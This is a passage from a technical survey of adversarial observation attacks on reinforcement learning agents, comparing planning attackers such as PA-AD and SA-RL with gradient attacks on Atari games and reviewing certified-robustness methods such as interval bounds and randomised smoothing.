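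A greedy attacker changes the robot's action whenever it can. It sends the robot down the road, then makes it change lanes, which has no effect, so the robot earns 6. An attacker that looks for the lowest Q-value does no better. It also sends the robot down the road, because in clean play the road is worth 6 and the bridge 10.

A planning attacker works backwards with the worst-case equation, here without discounting:

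| State | Value without attack | Worst-case value | What the planning attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10 | min(10, 0) = 0 | makes the robot swerve |
| Road | 6 | min(6, 6) = 6 | nothing it does matters |
| Fork | 10 | min(0, 6) = 0 | lets the robot take the bridge |

The planning attacker makes the robot lose 10 points by changing one action, while the greedy attacker makes it lose 4 by changing two. The greedy attacker's first change keeps the robot away from the place where the attacker could do the most damage.

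*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* uses a similar layout to prove that the best-action loss can miss the strongest attack. It also gives counterexamples for attacks that use the worst action, the lowest Q-value or the largest divergence.

The Q-values differ by 4 at the fork and 10 on the bridge, so a timed attack with a threshold between those values would strike only on the bridge. But suppose the road gives a return of 11 instead of 6. The robot now prefers the road by only one point, so the timed attacker doesn't strike at the fork. It has no reason to strike on the road either, and the robot gets 11. The greedy attacker sends the robot onto the bridge and makes it swerve, which reduces its return to 0. Which rule works better therefore depends on the layout of the game.

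### Finding the best attacker is a reinforcement learning problem

Russo and Proutiere and Zhang and colleagues showed in 2019 and 2020 that planning the best attack on a fixed agent is itself an ordinary decision process. The agent under attack is called the victim. If the victim has no memory, the attacker's problem has these parts:

- **State:** the true state of the environment.
- **Action:** the altered observation that the attacker shows the victim.
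- **Reward:** the victim's reward with its sign reversed.
- **Next state:** whatever follows from the action that the victim takes after seeing the altered observation.

Any suitable reinforcement learning algorithm can train the attacker. The algorithm doesn't need the victim's weights or gradients, because it can treat the victim as part of the environment. Zhang and colleagues trained attackers this way for simulated robots in 2021, and later papers call the method SA-RL. If the victim has memory, the attacker's state must also include that memory's contents.

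For a victim that always takes its top-scoring action, Russo and Proutiere derived a useful identity. The value to the attacker of showing s′ in state s is

−Q(s, π(s′)),

where Q is the victim's Q-function *while the attack continues*. The attacker therefore only needs to know how bad each triggered action is under continued attack. Q-guided gradient attacks use the Q-values of clean play instead. At the fork, the bridge is worth 10 in clean play but 0 if the attacker is still active on the next step.

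Russo and Proutiere compared the attacks on a 6 × 6 grid where the agent tries to reach either of two corners and the attacker can shift its apparent position by one square. From most starting squares, the optimal attack stopped the agent from ever reaching a corner. Under the best-action attack, the agent still reached a corner from many of those squares, while the worst-action attack was nearly optimal. On MountainCar, a trained attacker network reduced the discounted return of DQN agents by an average of 28.5%, compared with 14.5% for the gradient attack.

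Attacking images is much harder because the attacker has to choose a value for every pixel. For Pong, Russo and Proutiere reduced the screen to four numbers that give the positions of the ball and paddles, and let the attacker shift one of these by one pixel. After 500 episodes of training, the attacker had lowered the agent's score from the maximum to almost the minimum. This method requires someone to identify the important features of each game. The threat model is also different, since moving the ball by one pixel changes a few pixels by a large amount and leaves the rest unchanged.

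### PA-AD: choosing an action, then finding the pixels

PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), the attack that *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* introduced, keeps the planning but avoids learning a value for each pixel. It has two parts. The "director" is a network trained by reinforcement learning to choose which action the victim should take. The "actor" uses gradients to find an observation that triggers that action, and needs no training. Against a victim that always takes its top-scoring action, each step works like this:

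1. The director looks at the true state and names a target action, â.
2. The actor searches the permitted observations s′ for the one that maximises p(â at s′) − the highest probability of any other action at s′. This is a targeted version of the margin loss, computed on probabilities.
3. The victim sees s′ and acts, and the environment pays a reward r.
4. The director receives −r and updates its network.

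The director can leave the victim alone by naming the action it would have taken anyway. In the robot example, the director would learn to name "bridge" at the fork and "swerve" on the bridge. If the actor fails to get the victim to take the named action, the victim takes another one and the director learns from the result. If the victim samples its actions, the director names a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far that way as it can.

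Searching over actions is much easier than searching over pixels. An Atari attacker that perturbs four frames directly has to output 28,224 numbers at every step. Even if each pixel could only change by +ε or −ε, there would be 2^28,224 possible perturbations, and most would trigger one of the same few actions. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so a director that searches over actions has at most 18 options at each step.

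The paper proves that PA-AD finds the worst-case attacker if the director learns an optimal policy and the actor always finds the best observation. Neither is guaranteed in practice. Gradient masking could stop the actor from triggering an action even when an allowed perturbation would trigger it, and training the director longer wouldn't fix that. SA-RL doesn't use the victim's gradients, so masking doesn't affect it in this way.

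The actor succeeds easily against ordinary DQN agents. In one test, 100-step PGD with ε = 0.005 made a Pong DQN choose a random target action every time. The same attack succeeded only 15% of the time against an image classifier with a similar network. The paper's explanation is that classifier training encourages a large gap between the correct label's score and the others, while DQN training only encourages accurate Q-values.

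If an attacker's budget lets it trigger every action in every state, the victim's worst-case return is the lowest return that any policy could get in that game. All agents would then tie, so a comparison of ordinary DQN agents needs a smaller budget.

### Results on ordinary agents

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* tested PA-AD on DQN agents in seven Atari games and A2C agents in six. It compared PA-AD with SA-RL and with gradient attacks based on the best-action loss (with and without momentum), the lowest Q-value or the divergence loss. The lowest-Q attack applies only to the DQN agents. The table shows eight of the 13 results, with standard deviations across 1,000 episodes.

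| Agent and game | ε | No attack | Strongest gradient attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Boxing | 0.001 | 96 ± 4 | 52 ± 18 | 94 ± 6 | 19 ± 11 |
| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 21 ± 0 | −14 ± 2 | 20 ± 1 | −21 ± 0 |
| DQN, RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 ± 4,447 | 5,765 ± 12,331 | 43,615 ± 7,183 | 0 ± 0 |
| DQN, Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 ± 1 | 12 ± 1 | 34 ± 1 | 9 ± 1 |
| DQN, Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 ± 2,716 | 2,337 ± 862 | 8,152 ± 3,113 | 2,304 ± 838 |
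| A2C, Pong | 0.0005 | 20 ± 1 | −11 ± 7 | 20 ± 1 | −13 ± 6 |
| A2C, RoadRunner | 0.002 | 34,367 ± 6,355 | 5,410 ± 3,058 | 36,550 ± 6,848 | 2,773 ± 3,468 |
| A2C, Seaquest | 0.005 | 1,752 ± 70 | 46 ± 52 | 1,752 ± 71 | 4 ± 13 |

PA-AD had the lowest average in all 13 cases, although its lead on the Seaquest DQN is small enough to be due to chance. The budgets were tiny. Pong's was 0.0002, about a twentieth of one brightness level.

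Most of PA-AD's advantage probably comes from its choice of actions, because its actor took only one FGSM step. The plain best-action attack also took one step but left the RoadRunner DQN with 17,012 points, while PA-AD left it with zero. The other gradient attacks took ten steps.

These results are also relevant to whether DQN agents are more fragile than policy-gradient agents. In all five games that appear in both sets, the researchers used a larger budget against A2C, but the A2C agents still kept more points than the DQN agents in four. However, the A2C agents sampled their actions, which required a more approximate version of PA-AD, so the attack may have been weaker against them.

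### Results on agents trained to resist attack

The same study attacked SA-DQN and RADIAL agents that their developers had released. All the gradient attacks, including PA-AD's actor, used 30 steps of ε/10, enough to cross the whole permitted range. Each average covers 50 episodes.

| Game and agent | ε | No attack | Best-action loss | Lowest of four gradient attacks | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
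| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 1/255 | 46,440 ± 5,797 | 40,422 ± 8,301 | 40,422 ± 8,301 | 38,652 ± 6,550 |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN | 1/255 | 39,102 ± 13,727 | 41,824 ± 7,858 | 40,572 ± 9,988 | 38,214 ± 9,119 |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN | 3/255 | 39,102 ± 13,727 | 9,808 ± 4,345 | 9,808 ± 4,345 | 1,366 ± 3,354 |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-A3C | 3/255 | 30,854 ± 7,281 | 30,198 ± 6,075 | 29,936 ± 5,388 | 29,768 ± 5,892 |
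| BankHeist, SA-DQN | 1/255 | 1,237 ± 11 | 1,235 ± 15 | 1,233 ± 17 | 1,237 ± 14 |
| BankHeist, RADIAL-DQN | 3/255 | 1,060 ± 95 | 801 ± 114 | 460 ± 310 | 397 ± 172 |
| BankHeist, RADIAL-A3C | 3/255 | 847 ± 31 | 644 ± 158 | 644 ± 158 | 620 ± 168 |

Training the attacker made little difference where few actions could change. On BankHeist, more than 98% of SA-DQN's actions are provably safe at 1/255, so the director had almost nothing to choose from. Training made a large difference against RADIAL-DQN on RoadRunner at 3/255, where two of the gradient attacks had clearly failed because they did less damage than random noise of the same size. The noise left the agent with 23,766 points, while the momentum attack left it with 35,598 and the lowest-Q attack with 39,866.

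On BankHeist at 3/255, the ranking of the two RADIAL agents depends on the attack. RADIAL-DQN scored higher under the best-action loss (801 against 644), but RADIAL-A3C scored higher under PA-AD (620 against 397). Both gaps are too large to be due to chance variation between episodes. Ranking each agent by its lowest average score under any of the four gradient attacks would have given the same order as PA-AD, without the need to train an attacker.

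A second experiment on BankHeist shows that this shortcut doesn't always work. It compared five A2C agents at 1/255, again over 50 episodes. One had ordinary training, two trained on observations altered by gradient attacks, and the fourth, SA-A2C, trained with a penalty like SA-DQN's. The fifth, PA-ATLA-A2C, trained in alternation with a PA-AD attacker.

| Agent | No attack | Best-action loss | Divergence loss | PA-AD |
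|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A2C | 1,228 ± 93 | 972 ± 99 | 1,095 ± 107 | 436 ± 74 |
| A2C trained on best-action attacks | 948 ± 94 | 927 ± 30 | 936 ± 11 | 704 ± 19 |
| A2C trained on divergence attacks | 743 ± 29 | 702 ± 89 | 752 ± 79 | 529 ± 45 |
| SA-A2C | 1,029 ± 152 | 902 ± 89 | 1,070 ± 42 | 836 ± 70 |
| PA-ATLA-A2C | 1,076 ± 56 | 957 ± 78 | 1,069 ± 94 | 862 ± 106 |

The ordinary agent scored highest of the five under the two gradient attacks but lowest under PA-AD. Its lead over PA-ATLA-A2C under the best-action loss was small enough to be chance, but its drop to last place was too large for that. It also had the highest clean return, which helps explain why it scored well under weak attacks. PA-ATLA-A2C may have had an advantage under PA-AD because it had trained against the same kind of attacker.

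SA-DQN, RADIAL, WocaR and CAR-DQN could also rank differently on Atari under a trained attacker than they do under PGD.

### When the attacker hasn't learned enough

An agent looks robust when the attacker trained against it has learned nothing. SA-RL barely lowered most of the Atari scores above, even though it trained for as many steps as PA-AD. On Freeway, the DQN agent's average score was 34 with or without the attack. An evaluator who used only SA-RL might have concluded that the agent was safe from planning attackers.

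The problem also occurs when observations aren't images. On MountainCar, where each observation has only two numbers, SA-RL reduced a DQN's return to −128, while PA-AD reduced it to −199.45 in the same number of steps, close to the minimum of −200. The researchers attribute the gap to the game's sparse rewards, which give an attacker little feedback to learn from. On CartPole, the two methods reached the same return, which is some evidence that both had found the best attack.

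The strength of a trained attacker also depends heavily on its training settings. The PA-AD researchers trained SA-RL and PA-AD attackers with 216 combinations of settings each, against a Walker2d agent whose return was 4,472 without an attack. Only one SA-RL attacker reduced the return to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it above 4,000. About 10% of the PA-AD attackers reduced it to between 500 and 1,000, and another 10% to between 1,000 and 2,000. Even with PA-AD, then, most settings made the agent look more robust than it was.

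Unequal effort can therefore bias a comparison. Suppose 10% of settings produce a strong attacker, and an evaluator tries three random settings on one agent and 30 on another. The chance of finding a strong attacker is about 27% for the first agent and 96% for the second. If the agents are equally robust, the first will usually look better.

Reusing one attacker on several victims causes a similar bias. Russo and Proutiere trained a MountainCar attacker against one DQN and tested it on three. The DQN used in training lost 49.9% of its discounted return, but the average loss across all three was 28.5%. If the three agents count equally, the other two lost an average of about 18%, not much more than the 14.5% average under the gradient attack. On CartPole, the attacker did about equally well against all three. They concluded that their attacks generalise well, which fits the CartPole results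 better than the MountainCar results.

An agent's success against an old attacker is also weak evidence about its worst case. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues computed the best attacker for an agent in a small grid with traps, and it repeatedly led the agent into a trap. They then computed a new policy, with memory, to beat that attacker, and the policy earned a nearly perfect return. Finding the new policy's worst case would require a new attacker trained against it.

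Training attackers takes a lot of computation. In the PA-AD experiments, each attacker on a DQN trained for 5 million frames, almost as many as the 6 million used to train the DQN itself. Comparing two training methods with ten networks each and ten attacker settings per network would take 200 attackers and a billion frames. To keep the comparison fair, the evaluator should try the same settings on every victim and plot the victim's return as each attacker trains. If the return is still falling, the attacker needs more training. The return may also level off only because the attacker is stuck. Running the gradient attacks as well ensures that a failed attacker doesn't determine the final score.

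### Trained attackers in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have tried to make attackers more efficient to train or to give them more information. *SEBA* (2025) attacked Rainbow agents, which use an improved version of DQN, without access to their weights. It lowered the average return from 34 to 10 on Freeway and from 8,858 to 982 on Alien. PA-AD, with full access to the gradients, did the most damage overall, but training it took 2 million environment steps and 2 million queries to the victim, while *SEBA* needed 80,000 steps and 400,000 queries.

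He and colleagues trained an attacker that generates each perturbation from a sequence of past observations, actions and perturbations, and tested it on six Atari games and on tasks with continuous actions. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to guide its changes to Atari frames. It reports more damage to a PPO agent playing Pong than PGD caused with changes limited to 1/255. This shows that the diffusion attack searches better than PGD only if its frames also stay within 1/255 of the originals.

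The large evaluation by Andam and colleagues used only continuous actions, so it can't show which attacker settings would work against an Atari agent. Alternating between training the agent and training the attacker requires twice as many interactions with the environment, according to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025).

Results labeled "PA-AD" may also come from different attacks. *CIVA* (2026), which attacks agents that learn a model of their environment, describes its PA-AD baseline as a network that outputs perturbations directly. This version has no director or gradient step and is closer to SA-RL. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes a director that learns a target action, but the loss it prints for deterministic policies omits the target and measures only the distance from the agent's clean action. This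 may be a misprint, but if the code uses this loss, the director's choice has no effect on the perturbation and the attack is greedy.

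## What can be proved about an agent's robustness

Even a well-trained attacker can only give an upper bound on an agent's worst-case return. A lower bound needs a proof that covers every permitted observation. Researchers obtain such proofs by calculating limits on the scores the network can output, or by adding random noise to each observation so that a small change can't affect the agent's behaviour much.

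### Limits on the scores

RADIAL calculates its score intervals with interval bound propagation, which starts from the range of values that each feature may take. In a layer that computes weighted sums, the lowest possible sum uses the low end of every feature with a positive weight and the high end of every feature with a negative weight. The highest possible sum uses the opposite ends.

Take an invented driving agent that observes two features, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 0.5. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can set each of them anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent has three actions:

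| Action | Score | Clean score | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3x₁ + x₂ | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Right | 2x₁ + x₂ + 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Brake | x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Without any perturbation, the agent goes left. No perturbation within the budget can make it brake, because the lowest possible score for left (1.6) is above the highest possible score for brake (0.8). If the same were true of every other action, no perturbation within the budget could change the agent's choice. But the highest possible score for right is 2.1, so this test doesn't prove that the agent will always go left.

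In fact, no permitted change can make the agent go right either. The score for left minus the score for right is x₁ − 0.3, which is always at least 0.1. The test doesn't show this because it compares the lowest score for left, which occurs when x₁ is 0.4, with the highest score for right, which occurs when x₁ is 0.6.

For a deeper network, the calculation goes through one layer at a time. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero between layers, so the calculation does the same to both ends of each interval. It treats each layer's inputs as if they could vary independently, so the intervals can become much wider than the true ranges. Convex relaxations account for some of the links between inputs, which gives tighter limits but takes more computation. The choice of method can greatly affect a trained agent's performance. When Oikarinen and colleagues trained SA-DQN with interval bounds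 instead of its usual relaxation, it still reached 21 on Pong but scored 0 on BankHeist, even without an attack.

### The action certification rate

The action certification rate is the share of steps at which such a test proves that no permitted perturbation changes the action. If the rate is 100%, as it was for the convex SA-DQN on Pong, the agent's worst-case return under attack equals its return without an attack.

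A low rate is harder to interpret, because the agent may be fragile or the limits may be loose. SA-DQN and RADIAL both use such limits in training, which makes the limits tighter for the trained network. An agent trained in another way might be just as robust and still have a rate of 0%. Certification rates are therefore a poor way to compare an agent trained with score limits against one trained without them.

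Oikarinen and colleagues point out that a high certification rate doesn't guarantee a high return under attack, because one early change can alter the rest of the episode. The rate also doesn't measure how well the agent plays. An alternative version of RADIAL had a certification rate of 100% on Freeway but scored only 21.75, while an ordinary DQN scored 33.9 without an attack. The RADIAL agent's score was the same at every attack budget, so it may have learned to ignore most of its input.

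### The greedy worst-case reward

The greedy worst-case reward, on which Oikarinen and colleagues found ordinary A3C agents as weak as DQN agents, estimates the return under attack from the same limits. At each step of an episode, the evaluator does the following:

1. Calculate the lowest and highest possible score of every action.
2. Find the action whose lowest possible score is greatest, and rule out every action whose highest possible score is below that value.
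3. From the remaining actions, choose the one with the lowest score on the true observation.
4. Play that action, add the reward to the total and move to the next state.

In the driving example, step 2 rules out braking because 0.8 is below 1.6. Left and right remain, so the evaluator makes the agent go right.

The result is an estimate because loose limits can make it too low, as in this example, and the greedy choice can make it too high. The action with the lowest score now may not lead to the worst outcome. With the delivery robot at the fork, the evaluator would choose the road and miss the greater loss on the bridge.

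An exhaustive version, the absolute worst-case reward, is calculated by following every sequence of actions that the limits can't rule out and taking the lowest return. This is a true lower bound if the agent and the game are deterministic. But if two actions remain possible at each of 80 steps, there are 2^80 sequences to follow, or about 10^24.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared the two versions on the first 80 steps of Freeway, checking whether a RADIAL-DQN agent was sure to score its first point. The versions matched at three of the five budgets. At the other two, they agreed on 37 of 40 episodes, and the greedy version was too optimistic on the other three. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one agent and one short task. The comparison also tests only the greedy choice, because both versions use the same limits and would share any error from loose ones.

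The table compares this estimate with PGD for agents trained to resist attack. The attacked and certified results use a budget of 1/255 and are averaged over 20 episodes.

| Game | Agent | No attack | 10-step PGD | Greedy worst case | Certification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,237.6 | 1,237.0 | 1,196.5 | 97.6% |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,344.5 | 98.1% |
| | RADIAL-A3C | 1,036.5 | 975.0 | 851.5 | 71.8% |
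| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.35 | 33.25 | 99.8% |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 89.4% |
| | RADIAL-A3C | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 75.5% |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 | 60.2% |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 | 99.4% |
| | RADIAL-A3C | 34,825 | 31,960 | 31,885 | 92.3% |

In most rows, the greedy worst case is close to the return under PGD, and the two measures rank the agents in the same order. The exception is RoadRunner, where SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN had almost the same return under PGD, but SA-DQN's greedy worst case was 0. SA-DQN also scored well above RADIAL-A3C under PGD but far below it on the greedy measure.

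SA-DQN's true worst-case score on RoadRunner is highly uncertain. The estimate of zero assumes that an attacker could exploit every step where the limits couldn't rule out a change of action, which was about 40% of steps. The trained attacker PA-AD left an SA-DQN agent with 38,652 points at this budget. The zero may therefore come mostly from loose limits, but no proof shows that a better attacker couldn't reach it.

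The Pong results show why the certification rate isn't a substitute for return. An attack could have changed RADIAL-A3C's action on up to a quarter of steps, but the agent still won every point when the evaluator made it take the lowest-scoring of the possible actions at every step.

### From changed actions to lost return

Under the bound that Andam and colleagues corrected, an attack reduces the return by at most 2R/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest absolute reward, times the share of visited states in which the attacker changes the action. For an agent that samples its actions, the bound replaces this share with the average total variation distance between the agent's clean and attacked policies.

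The constant comes from adding two kinds of damage:

- A wrong action can immediately cost up to 2R, because the reward can fall from R to −R. Over an episode, this adds up to at most 2R/(1 − γ) times the share of flips.
- A wrong action can also lead to states that the agent wouldn't otherwise have visited, where it may keep losing reward. This adds at most 2γR/(1 − γ)² times the share.

The 2020 version by Zhang and colleagues left out the factor of 1/(1 − γ) in the first part. For R = 1 and γ = 0.99, correcting this raises the constant from 19,802 to 20,000, which hardly matters in practice. Replacing the maximum distance over all states with an average matters far more. For an agent that always takes its top-scoring action, the maximum is 1 if even one state is vulnerable, and the 2020 bound then allows a loss of 19,802 however rare that state is.

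Even the new bound is very weak. With rewards between −1 and 1, an agent can lose at most 200, so the bound is informative only if fewer than 1% of visited states (200/20,000) flip. At this discount factor, the agent effectively looks about 100 steps ahead, so a 1% flip rate means about one wrong action in that time. The bound is this weak because it must also hold for games in which one wrong action ruins everything that follows.

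An action certification rate gives an upper limit on the flip rate, so we can apply the bound to the agents in the table, though only approximately because the theorem gives early steps more weight. RADIAL-DQN's rate of 99.8% on Freeway allows a loss of up to 0.002 × 20,000 = 40, but the agent scores only about 33 points in a whole game. Its rate of 99.4% on RoadRunner allows a loss of up to 120, but training rewards in that game are between 0 and 1 per step, so the discounted return can't exceed 100. The bound is informative only for the two results in the table with a rate of 100%, where the flip rate must be zero and the theorem isn't needed.

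Andam and colleagues also derive a bound that depends on how much a wrong action changes the expected return. If changing a single action and then playing normally never alters the expected return by more than 0.1, the constant falls from 20,000 to about 1,990, and the bound is informative for flip rates up to about 10%. This helps explain why an agent can still perform well after many flips in a game where single wrong actions matter little. The bound is less useful as a certificate, because the evaluator would have to prove the 0.1 limit for every state.

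### Adding noise to the observations

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's internals. The agent makes many copies of its observation, adds different Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each copy, and combines the network's outputs. If an attacker changes the observation slightly, the new distribution of noisy copies mostly overlaps with the old one, so the combined output can't change much. The guarantee applies to this smoothed agent, not to the original network.

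Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, used smoothing to certify DQN agents. Their smoothed agent averages each action's Q-value over the noisy copies and takes the action with the highest average. To find out how large a change the agent can withstand, they rescale the averages so that the lowest possible Q-value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the two highest averages are then q₁ and q₂, the certified radius is

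r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)].

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. No change with an ℓ2 length below r can alter the action.

For example, if the average Q-values are 8 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 and σ = 0.1, the rescaled values are 0.8 and 0.6, and the radius is 0.05 × (0.84 − 0.25) = 0.029. If the scale ran from 0 to 20, the same Q-values would give a radius of 0.014. The range of a trained network's Q-values is unknown, so CROP estimates it from a sample of states and clips any output outside it. Too wide an estimate makes the agent look less robust, and clipping changes the Q-values if the estimate is too narrow.

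In practice, the averages come from a finite number of noisy copies, so CROP subtracts an allowance for sampling error from the highest average and adds it to the second highest. With 10,000 copies and 95% confidence in each average, the allowance is about 1.2% of the range. The two averages must therefore differ by at least 2.4% of the range before CROP can certify any radius, which is difficult when two actions are worth almost the same.

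These radii are also hard to compare with results for ℓ∞ attacks. Changing all 7,056 pixels of an 84 × 84 frame by 1/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 84/255 = 0.33, about 11 times the radius of 0.029. More noise can increase the radius, but it can also make the agent play worse. Wu and colleagues found that Freeway agents could tolerate noise with σ up to 1.0, while values of 0.01 to 0.03 suited most Pong agents. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.03, certifying a radius of 0.33 would require Φ⁻¹(q₁) and Φ⁻¹(q₂) to differ by 22, which no realistic number of samples could establish. CROP's certificates for Pong therefore cover much smaller changes than an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 can make.

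### Certificates for the whole return

CROP also provides lower bounds on the return of a whole episode. Two of them treat all the noise in an episode as a single vector. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε at each of H steps can shift this vector by at most ε√H in ℓ2 norm.

Under the tighter bound, the median return under attack is at least as high as the Φ(−ε√H/σ) percentile of the returns with noise but no attack. If ε is one-twentieth of σ and the episode lasts 200 steps, this is the 24th percentile. At 2,000 steps, it is close to the 1st, so the bound becomes much weaker as episodes get longer. The other bound is on the average return, which defines worst-case return in this setting. It allows a loss of 56% of the range of possible returns in the 200-step example, and more than the entire range at 2,000 steps.

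A third method searches the tree of possible episodes, as the absolute worst-case reward does. At each step, CROP calculates how large a change is needed to make the second-best action possible, then the third-best, and so on. If these sizes are 0.02 and 0.05, an attacker with a budget of 0.03 could trigger only the top two actions, so the search follows both. The lowest return on any branch is a lower bound on the smoothed agent's return. The method needs a deterministic game, and on Pong it gave non-zero bounds only with little noise and over a small range of budgets.

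*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) considers an attacker who adapts during the episode. After the agent acts, the attacker can infer something about the noise the agent saw and use this to choose the next perturbation. The proofs for image classifiers don't cover this case because they assume the perturbation doesn't depend on the noise.

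In policy smoothing, the agent adds noise to each observation once and acts on the result. The attacker has a total ℓ2 budget B for the episode and can spend more of it at critical moments. If the smoothed agent reaches some score with probability p when nobody attacks, it still reaches that score under attack with a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

An agent that wins 95% of its games without an attack is therefore guaranteed to win at least 74% under attack if B equals σ, and at least 36% if B is twice σ. For games with many possible scores, Kumar and colleagues apply the formula to the probability of exceeding each score and combine the results into a bound on the average return.

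The proof shows that no adaptive attacker can do better against this bound than one who spends the whole budget on one feature of the first observation. Kumar and colleagues also construct a one-step game in which that attacker reduces the probability to exactly the bound, so any tighter bound requires an assumption about the game or the agent. Setting B = ε√H gives CROP's percentile formula, so that formula also holds against adaptive attackers.

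The experiments included a version of Pong that ends after one point, usually in about 100 steps, and the first 250 steps of Freeway. On Pong and CartPole, the certified lower bound for the smoothed agent was higher than the measured return of an undefended agent under attack. The smoothed agent was therefore more robust against this kind of attacker. The certificates come from 10,000 episodes and hold with 95% confidence.

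Kumar and colleagues also attacked the smoothed agents, which kept much more of their return than the certificates guaranteed. They couldn't tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak. Their certificates did not scale to a full game of Pong. Even in the one-point version, an attacker who changes every pixel by 1/255 for 100 steps uses a total ℓ2 budget of about 3.3. Guaranteeing a 74% win rate against that attacker for an agent that normally wins 95% would require a σ of about 3.3, more than three times the range from black to white.

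*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds on the same kind of agent and uses optimisation to bound the average return directly.

### Restoring the clean return of smoothed agents

Noise usually makes an agent play worse. In *Breaking the Barrier*, Sun, Gao and Weng (2024) compared earlier smoothed DQN agents with unsmoothed agents of the same kinds. The smoothed agents earned substantially less reward in clean play and did no better under attack. Sun and colleagues attribute this to adding noise only after training. That explanation fits CROP but not policy smoothing, which also adds noise during training.

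Their own agent, S-DQN, puts a second network in front of an already trained DQN and trains it to remove noise from the observation while keeping the Q-values accurate. S-DQN then runs on many noisy copies of the observation, and the action chosen for each copy counts as one vote. The radius formula is the same as CROP's, except that q₁ and q₂ are shares of the vote, so the range of the Q-values doesn't have to be estimated. With σ = 0.1 and a vote of 97% to 3%, the radius is 0.19.

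S-DQN scored 20.4 on Pong, 34.0 on Freeway and 47,480 on RoadRunner in clean play, so smoothing need not reduce return much in these games. Sun and colleagues also found that ordinary attacks could make the smoothed agent look much more robust than it was. Ordinary PGD computes its gradient on an observation without noise, whereas the agent acts on noisy ones. Their S-PGD adds noise before computing the gradient and tries to move the agent away from the action that won the vote. They adapted PA-AD in the same way and called it S-PA-AD. All four attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels.

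| Game | No attack | PGD | S-PGD | PA-AD | S-PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 18.6 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 | 19.8 | 13.0 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On Freeway, S-DQN lost 2 points under ordinary PGD and more than 27 under S-PGD. Using the same PGD code on a smoothed and an unsmoothed agent would therefore have unfairly favored the smoothed one. Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between the two attacks on S-PPO, a smoothed PPO agent for continuous actions.

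S-DQN's certificates cover much smaller changes, so these losses don't contradict them. Even a vote of 99.9% to 0.1% certifies a radius of only 3.1σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the smoothing noise. Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 frame by 0.05 produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of 4.2, so certifying it with the same vote would require a σ of about 1.4.

### Whether certificates and attacks rank agents alike

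Wu and colleagues certified agents from nine training methods, then attacked the smoothed versions with PGD. The return under PGD never fell below the certified bound, as expected if the proofs are correct. For the tree search, the bound equalled the return under PGD over a wide range of budgets, so both were the exact worst case. The bound on the average return was much looser. Some agents with the same return under PGD had very different certificates, so agents that perform equally under attack can differ greatly in how much robustness can be proved.

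On Freeway, RADIAL had the largest certified radii and the highest certified returns. The convex version of SA-DQN came second in the tree search. The unsmoothed agents ranked in the same order under PGD at 3/255. On Pong, the convex SA-DQN had the largest certified radii and beat RADIAL in the tree search. Its action certification rate at 1/255 was also higher, at 100% compared with RADIAL's 89.4%.

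Under a PGD attack on Pong at 5/255, RADIAL-DQN won every point and SA-DQN lost almost every one, which reverses their ranking by certificates. Both rankings can be correct, because the attack makes larger changes than the certificates cover. SA-DQN has the stronger guarantee at 1/255 but is known to fail at 5/255, where RADIAL-DQN's worst case remains unknown.
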